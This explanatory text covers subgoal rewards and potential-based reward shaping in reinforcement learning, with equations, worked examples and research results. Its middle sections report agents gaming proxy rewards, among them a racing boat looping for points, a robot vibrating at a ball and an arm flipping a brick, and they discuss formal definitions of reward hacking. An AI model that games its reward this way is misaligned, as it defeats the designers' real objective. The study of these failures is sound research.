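Relabelling works best when the states the agent reaches by accident resemble the ones it will have to reach later. A robot that misses a target has still moved an object somewhere, but a failed proof is rarely a good proof of anything else. Chance can also mislead the agent, because a relabelled attempt in which it slipped and landed on a square by luck looks just like one in which it went there on purpose.

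An agent that takes goals as inputs can also develop something like a subgoal reward that nobody programmed. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) found that such an agent explored as if it earned a reward for visiting states whose internal representation resembled the goal's. When the experimenters gave one patch of the environment the same representation as the goal, the agent often detoured through it, even on attempts that later reached the real goal.

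### Managers, workers and options

Another approach divides the agent into one part that chooses subgoals and another that learns to reach them. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton, 1993) arranges an agent as a hierarchy of managers. Each manager sets tasks for the level below and rewards it for completing them, even if the tasks were badly chosen. The lower level can therefore learn to carry out instructions while the manager is still learning which ones to give.

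The reward for carrying out an instruction is a pseudo-reward, like the bonuses for the coffee robot's separate policies, and it doesn't add to the whole agent's return. In the river puzzle, a worker could earn a pseudo-reward for each goat it lands on the far bank. But a manager rewarded only when everyone is across would have no reason to keep asking for goats.

Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh provided a more general framework in 1999. An option consists of a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. "Leave the room" can start anywhere in the room and stops at a door. A higher-level policy chooses among options as an ordinary policy chooses among actions. If the agent starts option o in state s and it runs for k steps, its value is

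$$Q(s, o) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k} + \gamma^k V(S_{t+k})\big]$$

where V is the value of carrying on from the state in which the option stops. With two options of five choices each, the higher level in the ten-choice task makes two decisions instead of ten, so credit has a much shorter way to travel. A programmer can write an option's policy by hand, and then it needs no pseudo-reward. If the agent has to learn the policy, the usual solution is to reward it for reaching a subgoal.

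Thomas Dietterich's MAXQ method, which he published in full in 2000, divides a task into a tree of subtasks and divides the value in the same way. For a parent task i that calls subtask a in state s,

$$Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)$$

V(a, s) is the reward the agent expects while subtask a is running, and C(i, s, a) is the reward it expects after a finishes, until the parent task i is complete. Only C depends on the parent task, so a robot that has learned to leave a room can use the same policy and V in every task that involves leaving that room.

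### The room with two exits

Dietterich also showed a drawback of this reuse. In his example, a robot starts in the left-hand room of a two-room building and must reach a goal in the right-hand room. Two doors connect the rooms. One subtask is to leave the left-hand room, and another is to get from the door to the goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, with no discounting, and the distances are as follows.

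| Door | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| lower | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| upper | 5 | 2 | 7 |

If both doors give the same pseudo-reward, the part that handles leaving the room takes the lower door, because it is closer. The part that handles the right-hand room then takes the shortest path from there. Each part achieves its own subgoal as well as possible, but the journey takes 11 steps instead of 7. The coffee robot that went to the nearest machine had the same problem.

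Dietterich calls a policy recursively optimal if each part does as well as possible at its own subtask, given how the parts below it behave. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it gets the best overall result that this division into subtasks allows. The 11-step journey is recursively optimal, and the 7-step journey is hierarchically optimal. A hierarchically optimal policy may still fall short of the best possible policy, because a poor division into subtasks can rule that policy out. MAXQ is designed to find recursively optimal policies because a part trained without regard to what comes next doesn't have to be retrained when the goal moves.

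A designer who wants the 7-step journey could make each door a separate subtask and let the manager choose between them. Alternatively, the designer could give the upper door a higher pseudo-reward. The extra reward should be 6, because the lower door is 6 steps further from the goal. If it is only 1, the robot still takes the lower door. If it is 10, a robot that is 1 step from the lower door and 8 from the upper one goes to the upper door, even though the lower route is shorter from there, at 9 steps rather than 10.

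The right premium is the difference in value between the two doors, which the agent can estimate for itself. Sutton, Machado and colleagues use this in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In simplified notation, the policy for a subtask maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k} + \gamma^k \big(\hat v(S_{t+k}) + b\, x(S_{t+k})\big)\big]$$

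The R terms are the task's ordinary rewards along the way, and v̂ is the estimated value of the state where the subtask stops. The last term is a bonus b for some feature x of that state, such as being in a doorway. With accurate estimates, the lower door is worth −3 − 8 = −11 and the upper door is worth −5 − 2 = −7, so the robot takes the upper one. Adding the same bonus at both doors doesn't change the choice.

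The formula above also counts penalties along the way. If crossing a wet patch of floor carries a penalty of 10, a policy rewarded only for reaching the door quickly will walk straight through it, but one trained on the formula will go around if the detour is short enough. In their experiments, Sutton and colleagues found that options learned this way were much more useful for planning than options that took the shortest path to a bottleneck such as a doorway.

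The repair works only as well as the value estimates, which depend on the same scarce reward that made subgoals attractive. If v̂ is still 0 at both doors, the robot takes the nearer one, as before. The bonus can also be too large. If only the lower door has a bonus, and it is more than 4, the robot again goes there. This does little harm if a manager can choose another option, but it is harmful if the robot has to use this one.

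More recent work uses hierarchies without forcing the agent to follow them. Lo and colleagues describe an earlier method that plans only among landmark states, so its policy can only travel from one landmark to the next, even when a direct route would be better. In their own method, the agent plans among subgoals to estimate how promising they are, then uses those estimates in a potential-based shaping reward. This lets the agent take any route and leaves the best policy unchanged. Very badly chosen subgoals can still make its performance worse, since preserving the best policy doesn't guarantee that the agent will find it quickly.

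Another mismatch between manager and worker arises because the worker keeps changing as it learns. An instruction that fails today may succeed later in training, so it is hard to tell whether the instruction or the worker was at fault. According to *S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026), an earlier method called HIRO handles this in hindsight. When the worker misses its subgoal, HIRO records the attempt as if the manager had asked for the state the worker reached.

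Srivastava and Jerath's own method adds a shaping reward when the manager chooses subgoals with predictable results. Such a manager would send the worker to a hallway junction rather than through a narrow doorway where it might get stuck. They report that the method outperformed HIRO and another earlier method on simulated navigation tasks with a four-legged robot. But the worker's reward still depends only on how close it gets to its target, so it would cross the wet floor if that were the quickest way there.

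The number of subgoals matters too. *Skill-Latent Rewards* (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2026) used a language model to propose subgoals for an agent in a grid world that had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. An agent was trained on each proposed list, and the list with the highest average return was kept. It had three subgoals: pick up the key, open the door and reach the goal. With a list of five, which added going to the key and going to the door, the agent learned more slowly and earned a lower return. The formula for the ten-choice task would have predicted the opposite. The longer list gave the agent more to learn from but required nothing new, since an agent has to go to a key before picking it up.

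## Why do agents collect subgoal rewards instead of finishing the task?

An agent leaves a task unfinished when collecting subgoal rewards earns a higher return than finishing. It may also do so when finishing would earn more but the agent isn't yet good enough at finishing to discover this. Experimenters have run into both problems since the 1990s, often even when the subgoals were on the way to the goal.

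### The bicycle, the soccer robot, the boat and the bricks

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. A penalty for falling over was enough to teach balancing alone. To get the bicycle to the goal as well, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal, but at first they didn't penalise it for driving away. The bicycle "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters around the starting point" (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). The agent earned reward on the half of each circle that took it towards the distant goal and lost none on the other half.

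Klassen simplifies the problem to a short row of states. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If each move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward is worth +2 and a step back −1, so a step forward and back earns 1 in total. Because rewards are not discounted, the 100 is worth just as much later, and the agent can always earn more by stepping forward and back again before reaching the goal.

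Parr (2024), in another set of slides, *Shaping*, describes an equally well-known soccer robot that was supposed to score goals and also received a reward for getting the ball. It stayed beside the ball and "vibrated", touching it over and over, and never tried to score. Parr doesn't say who ran the experiment or how large the rewards were, so this is closer to an anecdote than a result. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that some well-known "bugs" of this kind arise because the shaping rewards aren't differences in potential.

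OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a better-documented case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, but by OpenAI's account they were the game's own score, which means OpenAI had adopted an existing subgoal reward without noticing.

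In the fourth case, the designers set out to write good subgoal rewards. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another one. An episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. On each step, the arm earned 0.125 if its fingers were around the first brick, 0.25 if that brick was at least 3 cm above the table, or 1 if the bricks were stacked. The researchers compared four versions of the reward.

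| Reward | What the arm learned |
|---|---|
| stacking only | not the task |
| grasping and stacking | to grasp, very slowly |
| reaching, grasping and stacking | to grasp, much sooner, but nothing further |
| the same, plus smooth rewards for getting closer to the brick and then to the stacking position | the full task |

Popov and colleagues ran into three failures while designing these rewards. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In another, it flipped the brick instead of lifting it, because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. Flipping presumably raised that point far enough to count as a grasp.

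In the remaining failure, the arm grasped the brick properly but didn't stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Under the rewards above, a stacked brick gives four times as much reward per step as a held one, so holding isn't the best policy. But if the arm drops the brick in four attempts out of five and gets nothing after a drop, trying to stack gives an average of about 0.2 per step, while holding gives 0.25. The arm has to succeed more than a quarter of the time before trying to stack gives more reward than holding, and it can't improve without trying. The smooth rewards give up to 0.5 for holding the brick near the stacking position, which raises the required success rate to a half.

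### When looping beats finishing

For the bicycle and the boat, going in circles can be the best policy however skilled the agent is. Suppose an agent has just collected a bonus b. It can earn the bonus again by going around a loop of L steps, or it can walk L steps to the goal, which pays R and ends the episode. One more lap before finishing earns b but delays R by L steps. Compared with the bonus it has just collected, a reward L steps later counts for γᴸ as much, so the extra lap is worthwhile if

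$$b\,\gamma^L + R\,\gamma^{2L} > R\,\gamma^L$$

which simplifies to

$$b > R\,(1 - \gamma^L)$$

After the lap, the agent is back where it was and faces the same choice. If one lap was worthwhile, so is the next, and the agent never finishes. Looping forever is worth

$$b\,(\gamma^L + \gamma^{2L} + \gamma^{3L} + \dots) = \frac{b\,\gamma^L}{1-\gamma^L}$$

while going straight to the goal is worth Rγᴸ. The table shows the result for a bonus of 1, a goal reward of 10 and a loop of 10 steps.

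| γ | Looping wins if the bonus is above | Looping forever | Going straight to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.49 | 5.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 9.46 | 9.04 |
| 0.999 | 0.10 | 99.45 | 9.90 |

If the goal is worth ten times as much as the subgoal, the best policy switches from finishing the task to collecting subgoal rewards when the discount factor γ rises above about 0.9895. The goal would have to be worth about 10.5 times as much as the subgoal to prevent this at γ = 0.99, and about 100 times as much at γ = 0.999. The required goal reward grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

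Lowering γ helps in this example only because the goal is as close as the next bonus. If the goal is 50 steps away, going straight to it is worth 6.05 at γ = 0.99 and 0.77 at γ = 0.95, which is less than looping is worth in both cases. A low γ discounts the goal more than the nearer bonus, while a high γ lets the repeated bonuses add up to more than the goal. Looping is worth more at every discount factor because it beats finishing whenever b is greater than Rγ⁴⁰(1 − γ¹⁰), which never exceeds 0.82 when R is 10.

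A time limit changes the best policy again. With no discounting and a limit of 100 steps, going straight to the goal earns 10, and so do ten laps. The best policy is to make nine laps and then finish, for a total of 19. The agent can learn to finish this late only if it can observe how many steps remain, because otherwise it can't tell the last lap from the first.

### Five causes

Looping is only one of the ways in which agents in these cases collected rewards without finishing.

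| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent can earn the same reward again and again | bicycle, boat |
| The reward continues for as long as the agent stays near the subgoal | soccer robot, arm that learned only to grasp |
| The rewarded event only looks like the subgoal | flipped brick |
| The subgoal lies off the best route | grip that made stacking impossible |
| Finishing cuts off other rewards | arm that wouldn't stack |

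A case can have more than one cause. The soccer robot was rewarded for each separate touch, but a robot standing next to the ball can touch it repeatedly, so in effect it was rewarded for staying there. The boat would have lost further rewards from the targets if it had left the lagoon to finish the race.

The same behaviour can have different causes. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle went in circles because it could earn the reward for driving towards the goal on every lap. In Parr's retelling, the reward is a bonus for balancing, and the bicycle might go in circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall, which would end the bonus. A penalty for driving away from the goal would remove the incentive to circle only in Randløv and Alstrøm's case.

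The usual first repair is to pay each subgoal reward only once. This requires a memory of what the agent has already collected, such as a reward machine. It would have stopped the laps in the lagoon, and it would stop a language model from repeating a reasoning step to collect the reward for that step again. But a one-off bonus can still be worth a detour. If collecting it delays the goal by d steps, and the agent gets the bonus at the time when it would otherwise have reached the goal, the detour is worthwhile if

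$$b > R\,(1 - \gamma^d)$$

This condition is the same as before, except that the detour replaces the lap. With a bonus of 1, a goal reward of 10 and γ = 0.99, the agent will delay reaching the goal by up to 10 steps to collect the bonus. It makes the detour only once, which is much better than never finishing but still not what the designer wanted.

Giving the grasping reward only once doesn't solve the problem of the flipped brick, because the arm would still get that one reward without lifting anything. Solving it requires a better checker. Popov and colleagues justify their 3 cm rule by noting that the brick can be that high only if the arm is holding it. This is true of the brick as a whole, but not necessarily of the point on the brick that the program measures. Giving the reward once also doesn't help with the bad grip, which earns the same reward as a good one, just as the nearer of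 Dietterich's two doors earns the same reward as the farther one.

Popov and colleagues also avoided all these problems by not rewarding subgoals. They started each episode at a random point along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so the arm often began close to success. With a reward only for stacking, every arm they trained this way learned the full task within a million steps, which is less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. This method requires a working controller or a human demonstrator before training starts.

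### Can any subgoal reward be safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is possible to optimise one reward without any risk of doing worse by another. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under the two rewards. Given an environment and a set of policies, the two rewards are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

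$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Two rewards are unhackable if no change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Two policies may still have equal returns under one reward and different returns under the other, but the two rewards never rank them in opposite orders. The definition doesn't mention optimal policies because training often stops at a policy that is far from optimal, and Skalse and colleagues wanted to rule out any such change.

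Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the designer forgets the kitchen and rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot's only choice is whether to clean each room, it has eight policies, and the designer's and owner's rewards are unhackable. The kitchen is worth at most 1 to the owner, which can't outweigh a difference of 1 or more in the other two rooms. If the designer forgets the bedroom as well, the rewards become hackable. Cleaning only the attic then earns 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner prefers to have those two rooms clean.

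The two rewards were unhackable for the eight fixed policies, but they become hackable if the robot can also act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, half of the time, and another always cleans only the kitchen. The reward that leaves out only the kitchen is 0.5 for the first policy and 0 for the second, while the owner values them at 0.5 and 1, so the two rankings are opposite.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. Suppose two rewards are unhackable on a set of policies, and neither gives every policy in the set the same value. If the set contains an open set, roughly a policy together with every small variation on its action probabilities, then both rewards rank all the policies in the same order. The policies must choose actions, possibly at random, based on the current state alone. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, at least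 two actions, no unreachable states, and Markov rewards with finite averages. Within these assumptions, it applies however the environment behaves and whichever learning algorithm the designer uses.

The reason is that expected return is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a)$$

where F counts how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Small changes to a policy can shift these counts in any direction that the environment allows. If the two rewards increase in different directions, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. The only way to avoid this is for both to increase in the same direction, and then they rank the policies identically.

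The theorem still applies if we consider only policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain open sets. The result is more encouraging for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones. As long as at least two policies in the set behave differently, every reward has an unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently without giving them all the same value. But learning algorithms usually adjust probabilities gradually, so they don't stay within a finite set.

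### What the theorem means for subgoals

Suppose one reward is given only for reaching the goal, and another adds a bonus for a subgoal. If the theorem's assumptions hold, then no matter how small the bonus is, it either leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged, as differences in potential do, or lets some policy earn more reward than another that is better at reaching the goal. A reward that gives every policy the same value is also unhackable, but it is useless.

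In the loop example, with γ = 0.95, going straight to the goal is worth 5.99 and looping forever is worth 1.49, so the best policy is to finish the task. But suppose an untrained agent never loops and reaches the goal in only one attempt out of ten, taking ten steps. Its average return is 0.60, with or without the bonus. If training turns it into an agent that always loops, its return with the bonus rises to 1.49, while its return from the goal falls to 0. With a bonus of 1, looping earns more than any policy of this kind that succeeds less than about 25% of the time. With a bonus of 0.1, that threshold falls to about 2.5%. A small bonus is therefore mainly a risk for agents that are still bad at the task, which are the agents designers add bonuses to help. Whether training moves an agent towards the loop or the goal depends on which it finds first and how its algorithm explores.

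Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable pair of rewards doesn't have to lead to hacking. The definition requires only that two misranked policies exist, but training may never reach them, and the difference between them may be tiny. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts cases that hardly matter, such as a very complicated policy that would greatly benefit the designer but earns little reward. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest that later work could ignore small losses or weight each misranked pair by the probability that training will encounter it.

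In experiments with hand-made proxy rewards, hacking occurred in 5 of 9 settings. The experimenters built these proxies to study hacking, so the figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary subgoal rewards fail. The same line of work shows that early success can be misleading. In some runs, the proxy and the true return rose together for a while, then the true return suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A designer who stopped checking once the bonus seemed to be working would have missed the collapse.

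Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, defines reward hacking relative to a reference set of behaviours. Hacking occurs when an agent pursues a proxy that works within that set and, as a result, does worse at the true objective outside it. The boat race fits this definition well. Among people who race around the course as intended, a higher score probably does go with better racing, and they don't do what the agent does in the lagoon. Laidlaw's remedy lets the agent pursue the proxy but keeps it close to the reference behaviour, and he reports that this outperformed existing methods in realistic tasks. OpenAI suggested a similar approach in 2016, having the agent learn from human players, since nearly all of them try to finish the race. Both approaches need examples of acceptable behaviour, and staying close to those examples may keep the agent from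 finding a better solution than the people it learned from.

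## Which subgoal rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged?

A subgoal reward leaves the best policy unchanged if the agent has to pay it back whenever it loses the progress that earned it, and also when the episode ends. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved this for rewards based on a potential Φ, a number for each state that rates how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it gets the task's own reward plus a shaping reward of

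$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A policy is optimal with the shaping reward exactly when it is optimal without it, whatever potential the designer chooses. The proof relies on conditions, some of which are easy to break by accident.

### Why the payments cancel

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

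The potential of every state in between appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and a minus sign when it leaves. The discounts match, so the two terms cancel. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. If the episode never ends, the first term approaches 0 as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The agent can't change where it starts, so every policy loses the same amount.

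The same sum from any later state s gives a value of V(s) − Φ(s), where V(s) is the value without shaping. Klassen points out that this holds for every policy. A policy whose value is 0.1 below the best policy's without shaping is therefore also 0.1 below it with shaping.

In the river puzzle, let the potential be the number of passengers on the far bank (a crude measure of progress), and let γ = 0.9.

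| Crossing | Passengers on the far bank afterwards | Shaping reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.9 | +0.900 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.090 |
| 3 | 2 | +0.8 | +0.648 |
| 4 | 1 | −1.1 | −0.802 |
| 5 | 2 | +0.8 | +0.525 |
| 6 | 2 | −0.2 | −0.118 |
| 7 | 3 (end state, potential 0) | −2.0 | −1.063 |

The last column adds up to 0, so solving the puzzle is still worth 0.53. A farmer who ferries the goat back and forth gets 0.9 for each landing and loses 1 on the next crossing. At the time of the landing, that loss is discounted to 0.9, so the two cancel and shuttling forever is worth 0. With the plain bonus of 1 per landing, shuttling was worth 5.26 and solving the puzzle 2.06.

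The checkpoint loop stops being worthwhile for the same reason. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 made looping forever worth 9.46 and going straight to the goal 9.04. If the checkpoint instead has a potential of 1 and all other states 0, the agent gets 0.99 on arrival and loses 1 on the next step. Counted from the arrival, as before, looping forever is worth −0.99, because further laps add nothing, and going to the goal is worth 8.05. Both figures include the loss of 1, discounted to 0.99.

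### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change to the reward can make a worse policy optimal, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number. For example, if going around a loop earns even a small net reward, there is some environment in which the reward for reaching the goal is so small that looping is better.

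A designer who knows the environment has more freedom. Suppose the agent gets a bonus of 0.2 for setting out on the certain route of the two-route journey. This bonus isn't a difference in potential, but at γ = 0.99 it doesn't change the best route, because the certain route is already the best. At γ = 0.9, the risky route is better without the bonus, by 0.58 to 0.39, and the bonus reverses the order.

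*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that leaves a bonus unchanged unless it would alter which action is best, and then adjusts it just enough to prevent that. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, the method did better than the unmodified exploration bonus, while earlier methods for preserving the best behaviour did not. The method uses the agent's own estimates of value to determine when a bonus needs adjusting, so the protection in practice depends on how accurate those estimates are.

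### The numbered flags

In the 1999 paper's experiment with subgoals, according to Klassen, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order on a grid before going to the goal. Each step gave a reward of −1, with no discounting, and the state included the flags collected so far. In a simpler grid without flags, a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and otherwise in a random one.

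The potential was an estimate of the reward still to come. If the whole task takes about t steps and the agent has reached n of the five subgoals (the goal being the fifth), the estimate is

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\, t$$

The 0.5 comes from assuming that the agent is on average halfway to its next subgoal. With t = 20, the potential starts at −18 and rises by 4 with each flag. The goal must have a potential of 0, so reaching it adds 2. Every attempt that finishes therefore gets a total of 18 in shaping rewards, however long it takes, and the penalty of 1 per step still favours the shortest path. The agent can't put a flag back and collect it again, so it can't earn extra reward by going in a loop.

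The experiment compared learning without shaping, learning with this potential and learning with a more finely tuned one. Ng, Harada and Russell report that potentials based on subgoals or on distance can substantially reduce learning time. To set their subgoal potential, a designer needs only the order of the flags and a rough guess at the length of the task, and a wrong guess doesn't change which policy is best.

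The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. The best action then always has an average total reward of 0, and every worse action has a negative average, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. In the river puzzle, the first crossing would give 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.53 = 0, and taking the goat straight back would give 0.9 × 0.53 − 0.59 = −0.11. However, the designer would have to solve the puzzle to know these values.

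### Potential left over at the end

The shaping rewards cancel out only if the last state has a potential of 0. Otherwise, shaping can change the best policy, as Marek Grześ showed in 2017. Müller and Kudenko (2025) describe his result in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

Suppose the potential is the fraction of the work that the agent has completed, the goal reward is 1, and γ is 1. The agent has reached a potential of 0.9 and can stop at any time. If the designer forgets the rule about end states, an agent that quits now keeps 0.9. An agent that attempts the last step gets 2 if it succeeds (1 for the goal and 1 for the completed work) and 0 if it fails and destroys all the completed work. It will try only if it expects to succeed more than 45% of the time. Under the correct rule, quitting gives a total of 0 and trying gives an expected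 total equal to the probability of success, so trying is always at least as good.

The rule also applies to episodes cut off by a time limit. If the potentials are large negative numbers, resetting the potential to 0 at the cut-off gives the agent a large reward. In a grid experiment by Müller and Kudenko, some agents got stuck returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time, because ending there had brought that reward. In theory these agents would have found the real goal with enough training, but they didn't within the 250,000 steps available.

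### The missing discount

Designers often reward progress with the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This is correct when γ is 1, as in the flags experiment. When γ is below 1, it splits into two parts:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

The part in brackets doesn't change the best behaviour. The other part adds a reward of (1 − γ)Φ for every step the agent spends in a state, so it favours states with a high potential.

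A robot has reached a potential of 0.9, with γ = 0.99. It can wait there forever or attempt the last step, which either earns the goal reward of 1 or ruins the work. Both outcomes end the episode with a potential of 0. With the plain difference in potential, waiting earns 0 and trying earns p − 0.9 on average, where p is the probability of success, so the robot waits unless p is above 0.9. With the discount, waiting earns −0.009 per step, for a discounted total of −0.9. Trying still earns p − 0.9 on average, so it is better for any p above 0.

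Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, call this mistake a "semantic trap". They trained a vision-language model to estimate a robot arm's progress on a task from camera images, on a scale from 0 to 1, and used the estimate as the potential. The average success rate on three physical tasks was 85.0% with the correct form. Without it, the rate was 41.3%, and the robot tended to reach a good-enough state and stay there.

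Their simulated tasks come closer to testing how shaping affects learning speed. Across ten tasks, agents rewarded only for success ended with a success rate of 79.9%, and agents with shaping ended at 81.0%. The shaped agents needed 395 attempts instead of 560 to reach four-fifths of their final success rate. The theory would lead us to expect this, since shaping should change how soon an agent learns a task but not what counts as doing it well. On eight physical tasks the final gap was much larger, 95.2% against 68.0%, but the two groups of robots also used different learning algorithms.

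### Potentials that change or remember

A potential can change during training. In 2012, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the proof to potentials Φ(s, t) that depend on time. The proof requires that the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state be the same one used when it entered. If a state's potential is 0.5 when the agent enters and a model update raises it to 0.8 before the agent leaves, the value subtracted must still be 0.5.

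The potential may also depend on the history of an attempt. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Okudo and Yamada, 2021) extends the argument to this case and sets Φ to a constant η times the number of subgoals reached so far. For two navigation tasks, ten people each chose two subgoals by clicking on a map. For a robot arm that had to pick up an object and move it, five people described in words how they would teach the task. All five named the same two subgoals, reaching the object and grasping it.

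Okudo and Yamada compared these subgoals with random ones, with no shaping, and with a potential that was positive only in the subgoal states. The figures show how much training each method needed to reach a given level of performance.

| Task and level | People's subgoals | Random subgoals | No shaping | Potential only at subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, 50 steps to the goal | 36 episodes | 38 episodes | 54 episodes | 376 episodes |
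| Pinball, 1,000 steps to the goal | 64 episodes | 72 episodes | 101 episodes | 92 episodes |
| Pick and place, 60% success | 75 epochs | 175 epochs | 110 epochs | 189 epochs |

People's subgoals gave a statistically significant gain over no shaping only in the pinball task, where a ball has to get past obstacles. Random subgoals did almost as well in the two navigation tasks. Okudo and Yamada suggest this is because many random points happened to be on a good route, about 65% of them in the four rooms and 20% in pinball. In the robot task, no random points were on a good route, and random subgoals slowed the arm down.

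The last column shows most clearly that shaping can slow learning even when it leaves the best behaviour unchanged. A potential that is positive only at the subgoals has the same guarantee as the others, but in the four rooms the agent needed seven times as many episodes with it as without shaping. This is probably because the agent is rewarded for reaching a subgoal and then penalised for leaving it, even in the right direction. A potential that counts the subgoals reached so far doesn't drop when the agent moves on.

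In both navigation tasks, the best value of η was a hundredth of the goal reward. In the four rooms, learning got worse when η and the goal reward were both 1.

### Why a harmless potential can slow learning

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained what shaping does to a learner that keeps a table of estimated returns. Suppose one learner gets shaping rewards, and another gets none but starts with each estimate in state s higher by Φ(s). After the same experience, the first learner corrects its estimate in proportion to

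$$r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

The second learner has Q(s, a) + Φ(s) and Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) where the first has Q(s, a) and Q(s′, a′), but both learners make the same correction. Their tables therefore always differ by Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, both learners choose actions with the same probabilities. This holds for the usual ways of choosing actions, but not if the potential changes over time.

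Starting all estimates at 1, as Koenig did, is therefore the same as shaping with a constant potential of 1. A larger constant produces a step penalty. In the river puzzle with γ = 0.9, a potential of 10 in every state except the end states gives −1 for each ordinary crossing and −10 for the crossing that ends the episode. A plain penalty of 1 per crossing taught the farmer to let the wolf eat the goat at once. With the constant potential, solving the puzzle is worth −9.47, which is better than the −10 for that shortcut.

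Shaping only changes the agent's starting point, so a bad potential gives it a bad one. Müller and Kudenko showed that even a perfect potential can fail this way. They used the true values as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid. The agent learned quickly when its estimates started at 0, but didn't learn the task within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1.

The cause is how the agent's estimate of an action's value changes when it first tries that action. With a perfect potential, the best action earns 0 and the others slightly less. If the estimates start at 1, each one falls when the agent tries the action, so the agent has to try them all repeatedly. If they start at −1, the estimate for the first action it tries rises above the rest, and the agent keeps choosing that action. In general, the first try raises the estimate only if the reward, including shaping, is above (1 − γ)Q₀, where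 Q₀ is the starting estimate.

To fix this, they propose adding a constant to the potential of every state that isn't an end state. This doesn't change how the potential ranks those states, but it can determine whether the agent learns anything in the time available. In Cart Pole, where a cart has to balance a pole, agents learned faster than without shaping when the constant shifted each step's reward by zero or less, but hardly learned to balance the pole when it shifted the reward upward.

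The discount can also make the shaping reward negative for a small improvement. At γ = 0.99, moving from a potential of 0.9 to 0.905 gives a shaping reward of about −0.004. An agent that improves in small steps near the goal is penalised for each one, although the shaping rewards still add up to the correct total over the whole attempt. Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem with a potential that grows exponentially with progress.

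### Potentials scored by language and vision models

The main practical obstacle is finding someone to write the potential. A language or vision model can write it instead, and the guarantee seems to make this safe, since a mistake in the potential should only make training take longer.

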